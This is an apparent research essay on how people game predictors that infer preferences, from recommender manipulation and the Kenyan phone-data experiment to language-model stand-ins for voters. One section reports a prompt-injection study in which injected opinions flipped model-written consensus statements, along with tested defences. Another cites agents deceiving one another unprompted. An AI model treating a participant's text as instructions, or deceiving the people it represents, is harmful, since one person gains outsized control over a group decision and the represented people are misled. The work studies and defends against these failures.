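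With as few as 60 altered playlists, the model recommended the song up to 25 times as often as its share of the training data would suggest, and about 40 times as often as an average song that appeared equally often. Putting the song in the same position in every playlist achieved very little. A predictor can give a small group that understands it far more weight than its numbers justify, whereas 60 ballots in an election count as 60 however voters fill them in. Each fan also gives up almost nothing, so free-riding is less of an obstacle than it would be for 41 drivers who each had to change their habits for months. The researchers altered the playlists themselves, so the simulation shows what a disciplined group could achieve but not how many fans would join one.

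Such a group might not have to keep up the effort for long. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised field experiment in which a platform's temporary campaign changed how users behaved. The recommender learned from that behaviour, and the effects on engagement outlasted the campaign. The users were not trying to steer the recommender, but an organised group could exploit the same lasting effect.

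None of these studies used a predictor that made one choice for a whole group. Even in the campaigns, each user still had a separate feed. The music-player experiment came closest, because half the participants believed the researchers wanted to learn what the general population likes. These participants rated fewer songs and clicked less than those who expected personal recommendations. But what the researchers learned about general taste would not have affected them, so they had no reason to influence it.

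A direct test could use much the same player. The organisers would tell one group that everyone's listening would determine a single playlist they would all have to hear, and would ask a second group to choose its playlist by an ordinary vote. They could vary group size and how much listening time it takes to send a false signal. If they had recorded each person's tastes before anything depended on them, they could compare how far people in each group departed from those tastes to get the playlist they wanted.

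## Can a predictor be built to withstand gaming?

Families in Georgia hid or sold animals before the welfare inspectors returned, but left their land and buildings as they were. If the agency had known in advance what families would change, it could have given livestock less weight in its formula. Designers often lack that knowledge, and they usually defend against gaming by keeping the formula secret and retraining the model periodically.

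### Secrecy and retraining

Secrecy makes a predictor harder to game, because people who don't know what it rewards have to guess, and may waste effort on wrong guesses. But secrecy can fail suddenly, after a long period in which the predictions seemed sound, because people can experiment and formulas can leak. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) recounts a case that Bloomberg reported in 2015, in which a fraudster targeted a lender that judged applicants by their phone use. He studied the lender's decisions for several months, using 30 SIM cards to create different records, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. In Colombia, poverty scores began to bunch just below the eligibility limit after local officials received the formula.

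Retraining means collecting new data, along with the correct answers, and fitting the model again, but people respond to the new version too. Björkegren and colleagues simulated 10,000 people and a predictor that used three behaviours. The first behaviour was the most informative but also the easiest to fake, and half of the people could fake with a tenth of the effort that the others needed.

| Version of the rule | Weight on the first behaviour | Average squared error on the training data | Average squared error once people respond |
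|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | −0.02 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained three times | −0.02 | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| Chosen with gaming in mind | 0.29 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The original rule relied on the first behaviour, so people faked it. The retrained rule ignored that behaviour, so people stopped faking it, and in the next round of data it again looked like the best predictor. The weights were still swinging after a thousand rounds. Every retrained version looked accurate on its own training data, so a designer who checked only those data would have missed the problem. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate a case in which gaming does great damage. In other cases retraining settles on one rule, though possibly a worse one than the designer could have chosen at the start.

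### Choosing a rule with gaming in mind

The designer finds the rule in the last row by working out how people will respond to each possible rule and picking the one that will be most accurate after they respond. Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer showed in 2011 how to calculate such rules for problems such as spam filtering. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues built on their work in the 2016 paper *Strategic Classification*, which shares its name with this field of research. In that paper, the designer first commits to a rule, and people then change their behaviour, which carries a distortion cost for them. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the 2016 paper proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but also gave an efficient method for certain kinds of distortion cost.

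Björkegren and colleagues work mainly with a simple case that belongs to this tractable class. The rule is linear, so a person whose behaviour is b gets a score of a + wb, where w is the weight on that behaviour. The distortion cost is quadratic. Someone whose natural behaviour is b₀ loses ½c(b − b₀)² by doing b instead, so small changes cost little and large ones cost a great deal. If people want a high score, they choose b to maximise

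a + wb − ½c(b − b₀)².

They keep going until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when c(b − b₀) = w. Their behaviour is therefore

b = b₀ + w/c.

The shift equals the rule's weight divided by the cost. Doubling the weight doubles the faking, and doubling the cost halves it.

Suppose a council wants to score how much each resident cares about having a library. Half of the residents would naturally borrow 10 books in three months and the other half 20, and these numbers measure their interest exactly. The council sets w = 1, and every resident wants a high score. If c is 0.1 for everyone, they all borrow 1/0.1 = 10 extra books. The council can subtract 10 from everyone's total and recover the right scores, although the residents have wasted some effort.

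### Muddled information

The correction works only because everyone shifts by the same amount. Suppose instead that half of each group can fake at the cost of 0.1 and the other half can't fake at all. A resident with 20 loans may be a keen reader who borrowed as usual or a casual reader who borrowed ten extra books, and the council can't tell which.

The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik call this "muddled information". When some people can fake more easily than others, their behaviour reflects both what they want and how good they are at faking it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) explain in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their study, that Frankel and Kartik showed these hidden differences make behaviour less informative to anyone who relies on it.

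In the library example, a weight of 1 now produces an average squared error of 25, even if the council chooses the best value of a. The council would do equally well by giving everyone the same score. Suppose it retrains repeatedly and can somehow learn each resident's true interest each time. A weight of w then leads to a new weight of 1/(1 + w²). The weights go from 1 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61, and eventually settle near 0.68, where the error is 7.9. If faking took a third as much effort, the weights would never settle and would end up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13.

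A council that allowed for faking in advance would choose a weight of about 0.59, which would reduce the error to 7.2. It would then have to keep that weight even though 0.74 would fit the new data better. Loans look more informative when people fake less, but raising the weight would lead to more faking and an error of 9.2. Frankel and Kartik give the same general advice in their slides, *Improving Information*. A designer who can commit to a rule should put less weight on data that people can manipulate than repeated retraining would. They suggest search engines and government benefits as cases where designers may be able to commit. In lending, however, competing firms use whatever weights fit the current data best.

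### Measuring distortion costs in Kenya

To choose such a rule, a designer has to know how much people lose by faking each behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners recruited in Nairobi. They wanted to imitate lenders that base their decisions on phone records. Such lenders had reached an estimated 27 percent of Kenyan adults by 2018. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what an app inferred about them.

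The app ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts, installed apps and battery level. In some weeks participants earned the same whatever they did, so the app recorded their natural behaviour. In other weeks it offered or deducted money for a single behaviour, chosen at random. For example, it offered 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The team estimated a lower distortion cost for behaviours that people changed more for each cent at stake.

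| Behaviour | Estimated cost c, in cents | Cost of ten extra in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 2 cents |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 2 cents |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 24 cents |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 56 cents |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | $3.02 |

The last column applies the quadratic formula to the team's estimates. Sending texts was the easiest behaviour to fake. Receiving calls was more than twice as hard to fake as making them, since it requires someone else's help, but receiving texts was almost as easy to fake as sending them. People also gamed the app indirectly. Those it paid for missed incoming calls sent more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to ring.

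Complex patterns were generally harder to fake than simple totals. The online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) lists a cost of about 28 cents for making the number of texts sent vary more between weekdays, and over 3 million cents for adding a second to the average call. These figures use different units, so we can't compare them directly with the cost of a text. The largest figures probably mean only that participants barely responded to the payments.

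People also differed in how easily they could fake. Those who reported advanced technical skills found it about 9 percent easier than the rest. When the team allowed for unexplained differences between people, someone at the 90th percentile of faking ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. The conditions for muddled information were therefore met.

### From single behaviours to a guess about the person

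In the last phase, the app offered participants rewards if it classified them as having certain characteristics. One message promised up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified the participant as a high earner. Other messages concerned characteristics such as intelligence, which the team had measured with a standard reasoning test. Some participants learned only which characteristic the app was predicting, while others also saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed how much they would earn by changing their phone use.

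The team compared two kinds of formula, each using at most three behaviours. The standard formula fitted people's natural phone use. For income, it added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. Under the model, someone with typical costs would respond by sending about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395/0.035) but making only about one extra call (0.625/0.48). The robust formula, which allowed for this gaming, kept most of the weight on calls but cut the penalty for each text sent to 0.107 cents. It also replaced texts received with texts sent or received in the evening, which were slightly harder to fake.

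The team then measured how far each payment was from the one the person would have received based on their true characteristic. The typical errors, averaged over eight characteristics, were as follows.

| | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Participants knew only what the app was guessing | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Revealing the standard formula increased its error by 23 percent. Using and revealing the robust formula increased the error by only 9.3 percent over the secret standard formula. Both estimates are uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The 2020 version of the study put the increase for the robust formula at about 8 percent. Across all eight characteristics, the robust formula's advantage when participants could see it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), but for income alone the difference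 was not statistically significant.

The model predicted the robust formula's error well ($4.02, against an actual $4.13). For the standard formula it predicted $7.78, far above the actual $4.64, so people gamed the easily faked behaviours less than expected from the earlier payments. Much of the robust formula's benefit came from allowing for differences in people's ability to fake. When the team left these differences out, the model predicted the formulas' errors no better than if it had assumed that nobody would fake anything.

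The alternatives did worse than the robust method in simulations based on the Kenyan data. Retraining nearly matched it after about four rounds, but accuracy then declined, and predictions of intelligence ended up less accurate than before any retraining. Another simple precaution, removing the behaviours that are easiest to fake, also removed useful information. Average battery level, for example, was easy to change but was also among the best predictors of income or intelligence. In extreme cases, no behaviours informative enough to use were left.

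These results come from a modest test. Participants could earn at most about $10 a week, and phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income and intelligence. The team also had to use preliminary cost estimates during the experiment, though it later calculated that its typical formula achieved 90 percent of the improvement expected from the best one. Larger rewards would give people more reason to fake, and a formula with hundreds of behaviours would be harder for them to understand.

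### When people want different things

Everyone in the Kenyan experiment wanted a higher payment, so the researchers knew whether people would try to increase or decrease each behaviour. They also knew how much people stood to gain, because the formula's weight on calls was the amount each extra call earned. They only had to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

If a council uses records such as library borrowing to predict what residents want built on a plot of land, people who want a library may borrow more books, and those who oppose it may borrow fewer. When the only question is whether to build the library, this does no harm and may even help, because both sides exaggerate in the direction of their true preference. But with three options, the record that best serves a resident also depends on the neighbours' records. To correct for gaming, the council would then have to know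 what records the resident expects the neighbours to have.

The council wouldn't know how much the resident stands to gain either. The gain depends on the chance of being pivotal and on how strongly the resident prefers one option to another, a preference the predictor is meant to find out. An economist could try to estimate preferences and gaming together by assuming that residents correctly anticipate one another's behaviour. The accuracy of the corrected predictions would then depend on that assumption. The Kenyan experiment didn't test anything like it, because although some participants had to guess the formula, none had to guess what others would do.

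The formula for the effort of changing a behaviour may also need revising, because it assumes that people find it as easy to reduce a behaviour as to increase it. The Kenyan participants seemed to respond less when the app deducted money for a behaviour than when it paid for one. This difference matters more if some people are trying to increase a behaviour while others are trying to reduce it.

The estimates of distortion costs would still be useful. Sending ten texts takes the same effort whether the sender wants a loan or a library, so a council could pay randomly chosen residents to change their habits and measure the response without asking about the plot. It might not need to follow them for long. When Björkegren and colleagues repeatedly drew one week of incentives per person from their data, the average cost estimates were almost identical to the full ones. They also asked 171 people,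 including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond, but the correlation between these predictions and the measured costs was only 0.30. In simulations, a formula based on the predictions still reduced the error for income but made almost no difference for intelligence.

Given these differences in how hard behaviours are to fake, a council could avoid relying on the easiest ones, and it would have to be especially careful with anything people write. But this would not remove the incentive to game the predictor. A robust formula is designed to predict well even when people fake, whereas some mechanisms make distortion so burdensome that honesty is the best policy. The formula still turns behaviour into a decision, so Gibbard's theorem applies if faking has no downside.

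The Kenyan figures measure errors in payments to individuals, so they also don't show how often a council would pick the wrong option. A vote among the nine residents could still produce the right result after several wrong predictions if the errors cancelled out, but a single wrong prediction about the ninth resident would be enough to change a 4–4–1 result.

### No correct answer to learn from

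Retraining and robust estimation both need data on people whose correct answers the designer already knows. The Kenyan team had a survey and test results from participants. A lender eventually finds out who repays, though by then it may have lost money. No comparable event shows a council whether the ninth resident really wanted a car park.

Björkegren and colleagues note in the 2020 version that search engines, social media and spam filters also work without a definite truth. These systems estimate the quality of a web page or message from clues such as keywords and links, which people work to fake. Such systems can still be useful, but their designers can't calculate an error rate like the one in the Kenyan experiment without first choosing a measure of quality. For preferences, that measure is likely to be controversial. If a council judged its predictor by whether residents were satisfied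 with the new building, they might complain in order to influence the next prediction.

The best available answers would probably come from a survey taken before residents had any reason to think it would affect a decision. Like the old parking records, though, such a survey could work only once, because residents would then know that their answers might be used this way.

### The duty to explain

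In the Kenyan experiment, secrecy worked quite well. Participants who knew only what the app was trying to guess often misjudged what it rewarded. Across all the formulas, only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that would have raised their payment, compared with 75.4 percent among those who saw the formula. The secret standard formula was also more accurate than the published robust one. However, the design gave secrecy some protection it wouldn't have in normal use. Once participants had seen a formula for a characteristic such as income, the team never gave them a secret version of that task, so they couldn't apply what they had learned.

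The law can also limit secrecy. As Björkegren and colleagues point out in the 2020 version, articles 13 to 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. Participants in Kenya who saw the formula could look up the exact reward for every call, which is much more than a general description. The 23 percent loss is therefore an estimate of the harm from fully disclosing a simple formula, and telling people only which kinds of behaviour matter might do less damage.

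Partial disclosure can also discourage gaming because people who dislike risk have less reason to fake a behaviour if they are unsure how much it counts. This uncertainty makes no difference in the team's main model, where people care only about their average payoff. Deliberate vagueness defeats one purpose of disclosure, which is to let people know how they are being judged.

A right to an explanation applies less clearly when a predictor chooses one outcome for a whole town. A person refused a loan can ask how the lender used their data, but a decision to build a library is not about any one resident. The case for openness may still be stronger, because residents can't check that the council has chosen the right winner unless they know how it inferred their preferences from their records. But publishing the formula would also let the ninth resident work out how many books to borrow to change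 their predicted preference.

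## How accurate and how steerable are language-model stand-ins?

Some residents who understood the council's formula would use it to correct the predictor's mistakes about them. Suppose the ninth resident walks through the park every day to reach a parked car, so the predictor wrongly ranks the park first. The resident could take another route so that the predictor correctly ranks the car park first. This still counts as manipulation, but it makes the estimate more accurate. The council can't tell it from deception, since both look like a change of habit. The more often a predictor is wrong, the more people have an honest reason to alter their data.

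### Predicting policy choices in Brazil

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) reports an early test that he published in 2024 with Grandi and Hidalgo, the scholar who proposed augmented democracy. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from a set of 67 in the candidates' programmes. The team trained six language models, all since superseded, on the choices of half the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from age, sex, education, location and political orientation.

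The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 was right 70.4 percent of the time. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models did better than a party-line rule under which left-wing voters always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When both policies came from the same candidate's programme, the party-line rule could make no prediction, but the models were still right 65 to 77 percent of the time.

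These models predicted what a type of person would choose, so two volunteers with the same details got the same prediction. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. Some groups would therefore have more reason than others to correct their data. Swapping the order of the two policies could also change a model's answer, in some cases more than 30 percent of the time.

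The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The team calculated how often the volunteers chose each policy over its rivals, then tested how well a small sample could reproduce these rates. The choices of a random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in these rates between policies. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers, from a model trained on that sample, raised the figure to about 75 percent.

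Nine residents are too few for errors to cancel out so reliably. If a model predicted each resident's choice between the park and the library with 76.7 percent accuracy and independent errors, it would get all nine right only about 9 percent of the time.

### How much does personal information add?

Later studies gave models far more information about each person, with mixed results. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) scored each stand-in by how close its answers came to the real person's. Stand-ins with rich personal data scored 0.748, those with only demographic details scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. If real answers were spread evenly along a scale, always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75 on such a measure.

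Personal data did help the models predict who would give higher or lower answers than others, but the correlation remained modest. The stand-ins' answers also varied less than real people's, which is a particular problem for people with unusual views. A model that pulls its predictions towards the average may miss the one resident who wants a car park.

Interviews may give stand-ins better information than demographic details alone. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study that divided each stand-in's accuracy by the person's own consistency when answering the same questions two weeks later. A score of 1 means the stand-in matches the person's answers as closely as the person's two sets of answers match each other. On the General Social Survey, an American opinion survey, stand-ins scored 0.74 with demographic details alone, 0.83 with interviews, and 0.86 with interviews and survey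 answers. They scored only 0.66 on economic games.

The two evaluations use different measures, so we can't compare their scores directly. The first tested stand-ins on questions unlike those in their data, which may explain why personal information added so little. A one-off question about an empty plot would probably also be unlike the questions in a stand-in's data.

A model with low average error can also fail to represent individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models predicting personality often stayed close to the population average, which is usually a safe guess. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only within limits.

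A stand-in could leave difficult questions to its owner. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a system answered survey questions for crowd workers only when the model's confidence exceeded 75 percent, which it did for 51 percent of questions. Those answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. Schneier and Sanders's proxy would also ask its owner when unsure. But if the owner's answer affects a vote, the owner can misreport, just as on a ballot.

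### Voting for people who stay at home

Stand-ins could also fill in ballots for people who don't vote. *Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested this with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, using data from American elections and a 2023 vote on local projects in Aarau, Switzerland. In Aarau, 1,703 people voted on which of 33 projects to fund with 50,000 Swiss francs (Pournaras, 2025, *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*). Each voter divided ten points among at least three projects, a minimum the organisers set to stop voters from strategically giving all their points to one project. Voters could still have given one project eight points and two others one each, but few did.

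The stand-ins agreed with the real voters 82.3 percent of the time in two-way American contests. In Aarau, agreement on individual ballots, measured by comparing pairs of projects, was only 5.2 percent for the actual vote and 27.2 percent for a hypothetical vote held beforehand. The models' choices also depended heavily on the ballot format. When it changed, people's preferences stayed 97.1 percent consistent, compared with 72.1 percent for GPT-3.5 and 78.3 percent for Llama 3. Whoever designs the ballot could therefore affect the result even if nobody alters any personal data.

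The overall results were more accurate. Two methods that aim to represent voters proportionally picked winners that matched the human result 68.8 percent of the time on average. One of them, equal shares, gives every voter control over an equal part of the budget. The usual method, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out, matched the human result much less often.

The researchers also simulated an election in which 126 of 252 voters stayed home because they were less engaged in politics. Adding stand-ins for 94 of them restored much of the agreement with the full-turnout result under equal shares. The recovery was up to 50 percent greater than when the absent voters were chosen at random. A town might reasonably use such stand-ins to check whether low turnout had changed a result. An absent voter whose ballot was predicted wrongly would still have reason to correct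 the data behind it.

### Instructions that change the vote

Low participation has led to a similar proposal for company votes. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, note that only 2 percent of eligible investors joined a pilot by the fund manager Vanguard that let them choose a voting policy. They suggest having a model estimate how likely each investor would be to support a proposal. The fund would add up these probabilities, weighted by investment, and could then vote with the majority or split its votes in proportion. They present a research agenda and do not test the model's accuracy.

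The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to a yes-or-no proposal, because there are only two outcomes. But counting votes as probabilities gives investors another reason to exaggerate. If the model gives an investor a 60 percent chance of supporting a proposal, only 0.6 of that investor's vote counts in favour. An investor who wants the proposal to pass would do better to appear certain. The fund could avoid this by rounding each probability to a yes or no, which Fulay and colleagues also allow.

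They also suggest that future models might predict how investors would vote if they had more time and knowledge. Such a prediction would be hard to check, because an investor who objected might be less informed than the imagined version. A model's instructions can matter as much as its data. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a model read a voter's biography and predicted a vote on a policy. Its prediction sometimes changed when it was told to act as a trustee, who serves the voter's long-term interests, instead of a delegate, who follows the voter's wishes.

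The sources a model can consult also affect its advice. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* describes an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election in which five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters. The researchers attributed this to the sources the models could access. If stand-ins rely on such sources, someone who controls access to them could influence many votes without altering any voter's data.

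### Habermolt

Some people already use stand-ins that both argue and vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views and joins discussions while the user is away. In each discussion, the agent writes an opinion on the user's behalf. It may also propose a consensus statement, and it ranks all the agents' proposed statements. The site combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which picks a winner from majority comparisons between pairs of statements. The paper analyses 140 discussions and 159 agents.

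The study had no direct measure of accuracy, so it tested whether the opinions in each discussion were as varied as we would expect from different people. On a scale where 1 is the closest possible match, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745. This fell to 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

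This suggests that the agents often defaulted to the model's usual answer to a question. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the team had only 33 interview-based opinions, and people willing to be interviewed may have more distinctive views.

Users could edit their agent's work at any time, and a weekly email drew attention to possible mistakes, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had revised an opinion. Most people evidently don't correct a prediction just because they have a reason to, at least when they have little at stake. An edit also didn't show whether the agent had misrepresented the user or the user had changed their mind, and an edit meant to influence the result would look the same.

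Low and colleagues also worried that agents would propose statements to win rather than to represent their users. Using two other language models as judges, they found that the site's method produced more representative statements than nine alternatives. The comparison did not test whether agents ranked the statements strategically. The theorem implies that they sometimes could, since the Schulze method with a fixed tie-break chooses one winner from many statements without a dictator. Each agent can also read all the opinions in a discussion, which would help it rank strategically.

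### When the footprint is text

Systems like Habermolt depend on what people write or say, which is as easy to fake as a ballot. Unlike records of library loans, text also allows prompt injection, in which someone writes a contribution that acts as an instruction. This is possible because a language model receives its developer's instructions and people's contributions together as text.

Borrowing books could change only the estimate of the ninth resident's own ranking, while an injected instruction could also change how the model treats the other eight residents. The proof for footprints also covers injected instructions, but a successful injection can give one person far more influence than a ballot would.

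Gudiño-Rosero tested how easily injected text could sway a model that writes consensus statements. The test used data from a 2023 British experiment in which a model summarised the opinions of groups of about five people on public policy questions. For 62 of these questions, the researchers replaced one person's opinion with text intended to make the statement support or oppose the policy. They ran seven models with and without the injected text, and a classifier labelled each statement as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous. The analysis included only cases where the original statement matched the group's majority view.

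Evenly balanced groups were the most vulnerable. Text supporting a policy turned 79 percent of ambiguous statements and 58 percent of disagreeing ones into agreement. Text opposing a policy turned 49 percent of ambiguous statements and 35 percent of agreeing ones into disagreement. Part of this effect may be unrelated to prompt injection, because replacing one honest opinion with its opposite can also change the majority in a closely divided group.

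Among the attacks, direct commands and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, false authority or invented statistics. The models seem to have been more prone to treating a participant's opinion as an instruction than to being persuaded by it. In nearly all the models, attacks favouring the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those favouring the positions of left-wing pro-independence parties.

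The researchers then added defences to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, one after another.

| Defences in use | Statements with the wrong stance |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A filter that deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| The filter, plus a summary of each opinion as a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Both of these, plus training to count the stances before writing | 20.2% |

The filter caught 99.3 percent of the attacks and deleted no genuine opinions, yet the error rate fell by only about ten percentage points, so most of the remaining errors can't have come from the model reading the injected text. The thesis notes that untrained models are bad at the arithmetic of finding a majority. The biggest improvement came from reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for listing each person's stance and working out the majority before it wrote the statement. Giving an untrained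 model a calculator instead left the error rate at 29.6 percent.

The full defence also changed the stance of about 15 percent of statements when there was no attack. The tests covered only attacks in ordinary readable language, and Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published filter and learn to avoid it. The defence also makes the system more like an election, because a model reduces each opinion to a stance and counts the stances. A participant can still gain influence by giving a false opinion, and no filter for injected instructions would detect that.

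### Stand-ins that vote strategically

A personal stand-in that is loyal to its owner can vote strategically on the owner's behalf, like the intermediary in the revelation principle, so the owner has less reason to lie to it than to a central predictor. The owner still has to decide how much to tell it, and *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses that separate choice as a strategic problem.

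This reason for honesty disappears if the developer makes the stand-in vote sincerely. With the other eight evenly split, the ninth resident would then do better by claiming the library as their first choice. Banning strategic votes by stand-ins would encourage owners to lie to their stand-ins. Allowing such votes would keep owners honest with their stand-ins, but the ballots would no longer reliably show what residents prefer.

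It remains unclear how well language models can find profitable false ballots. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) found no peer-reviewed measurements of this exact skill and designed a benchmark to measure it. The benchmark contains 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates, under five voting rules. The model casts one voter's ballot, and in half of the elections that voter can gain by misreporting. The model receives the voter's true preferences, the other ballots, the voting rule and the tie-break. A program checks every possible ballot to determine whether the model has found a profitable lie and whether a better one exists.

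The published paper contains no results for language models. It gives only baselines for judging them. In elections where a lie could help, an honest voter gains nothing, a random ballot improves the result 22 percent of the time, and exhaustive search always finds the best ballot. The random ballot succeeds 13 percent of the time under the Borda count and 30 percent under instant runoff. In elections where no lie could help, the random ballot is insincere 93 percent of the time, so a good strategist must also recognise when to vote honestly. The planned experiment would test four models under four sets of instructions, ranging from a request for sincerity to a request for the best possible winner, and would produce 9,600 responses.

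A stand-in that can run software may not need to reason out which ranking to submit. With five candidates there are only 120 possible rankings, so a short program could check them all. Finding out how everyone else will vote would be harder. Stand-ins that read one another's opinions, as Habermolt's agents do, would have a considerable advantage over a resident who has to guess.

There is evidence that models sometimes mislead without being told to. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues studied GPT-5.4 agents that gathered resources in a simulation and whose prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals deceived one another in 28.7 percent of messages, compared with 21.7 percent for agents with competing goals. The higher rate among agents with aligned goals suggests that much of the deception was not a sensible way to pursue those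 goals. The experiment also didn't involve voting.

A stand-in might also be dishonest when honesty is its best strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that whether agents bid truthfully depended on the model, even in an auction designed to make truthful bidding a dominant strategy. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that people in laboratory experiments also sometimes misreport their preferences under strategyproof rules, perhaps because they don't understand or trust the rules.

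Auction designers can try to make the honest strategy easier to see. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests language models in sealed-bid auctions and in equivalent auctions where the price rises step by step, a format that helps people bid honestly. This approach is more limited in elections with three or more possible winners because of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

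## What new incentive problems does prediction create?

A voter who wants an election to reflect their preference accurately only has to fill in the ballot honestly. With a predictor, honest behaviour may not be enough, because even a good predictor makes some errors in a consistent direction. A common error is to estimate that unusual people's preferences are closer to the average than they really are. This happens because any one person's record is short and noisy, so the predictor combines it with what it has learned about everyone else, which makes its estimates more accurate on average.

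Suppose the council estimates how much each resident wants a library, and the average score is 5. The predictor gives a weight of 0.6 to a resident's own record and 0.4 to the average. A resident whose true score is 8 and who behaves naturally gets an estimate of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8. To get an estimate of 8, that resident has to behave like someone whose true score is 10. A resident whose true score is 5 gets a correct estimate by behaving naturally.

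The pull can also reverse a resident's ranking. Suppose the ninth resident values the car park at 8 and the library at 6, while the town's averages are 2 for the car park and 8 for the library. The estimates are then 5.6 and 6.8, so the predictor ranks the library first. To get the car park ranked first, the resident would have to behave like someone who values it at more than 10.

Even a rule that is strategyproof with ballots can reward exaggeration once a predictor supplies the votes. Suppose the nine residents use the median scheme to choose the size of a library, and one of them wants size 8. Four of the other estimates are below 6 and four are above 8. With ballots, the resident would name 8 and get it. With the predictor, the resident gets 6.8 by behaving naturally and 8 by behaving like someone who wants size 10. The system is still straightforward, because exaggerating this way is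 the resident's best choice whatever the others do, but it no longer rewards natural behaviour.

Exaggeration of this kind can make predictions more accurate. If everyone overstates by exactly enough to correct for the pull, the differences between people become larger relative to the noise in their records. If the best weight for natural behaviour is 0.6, the average squared error falls by 40 percent. But if the council then retrains the predictor, the best weight drops to 0.48, so people have to exaggerate more, and the next weight is 0.42. If exaggerating takes no effort, this cycle never settles. If only some people know about the pull or are able to correct for it, the council also faces the muddled information described earlier.

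The council could remove the pull and rely on each person's record alone, but the estimates would be noisier. *A Dynamic Matching Framework for Faster Child Adoptions* (2024) proposes predicting preferences because eliciting them truthfully is often impractical, and reports that even a predictor only modestly correlated with those preferences improves on decentralised matching. It does not analyse incentives when predictions contain errors. It conjectures that a consistent bias would do no harm if it left the order of proposals unchanged, but that highly variable errors might lead people to misreport.

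### When people only want an accurate prediction

People may have reason to mislead a predictor even when it is designed only to serve them. *The Model Selection Curse* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) studies a program that chooses for a user based on the user's data and data from a sample of other people. To avoid fitting random patterns in the sample, the program ignores any characteristic that seems to make little difference.

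Suppose a program chooses how many rock songs to put in a playlist. People who have visited a rock website would ideally like 11, and everyone else would like 10. The program has data on one person of each kind. Each figure is 1 too low four times in five and 4 too high the rest of the time, so it is right on average. The program ignores website visits unless the two figures differ by at least 5, which happens only when the visitor's figure is 15 and the other person's is 9. A visitor who has kept the cookie, the small file that records the visit, then gets 15 rock songs, which is 4 too many, while one who has deleted it gets 9, which is only 2 too few. In all other cases the cookie makes no difference, so visitors are better off deleting it.

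The user's data matter only when the program uses them, which in this example happens only when chance has exaggerated their importance. With a single yes-or-no characteristic, honesty is best if errors are equally likely in both directions. If they aren't, the incentive to misreport can persist even in large samples.

With several characteristics, an incentive to lie can arise even without noise. Eliaz and Spiegler (2022) showed in *On incentive-compatible estimators* that many small omissions can add up to a large error. Suppose one characteristic adds 5 to the ideal number of rock songs and two others each subtract 4. Half of all users have each characteristic, and the program ignores effects smaller than 5. It treats everyone as average on the last two characteristics, so it subtracts 4 songs from every user's total. A user who has none of the three characteristics and wants 10 songs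 gets 6 by being honest and 11 by falsely claiming the first.

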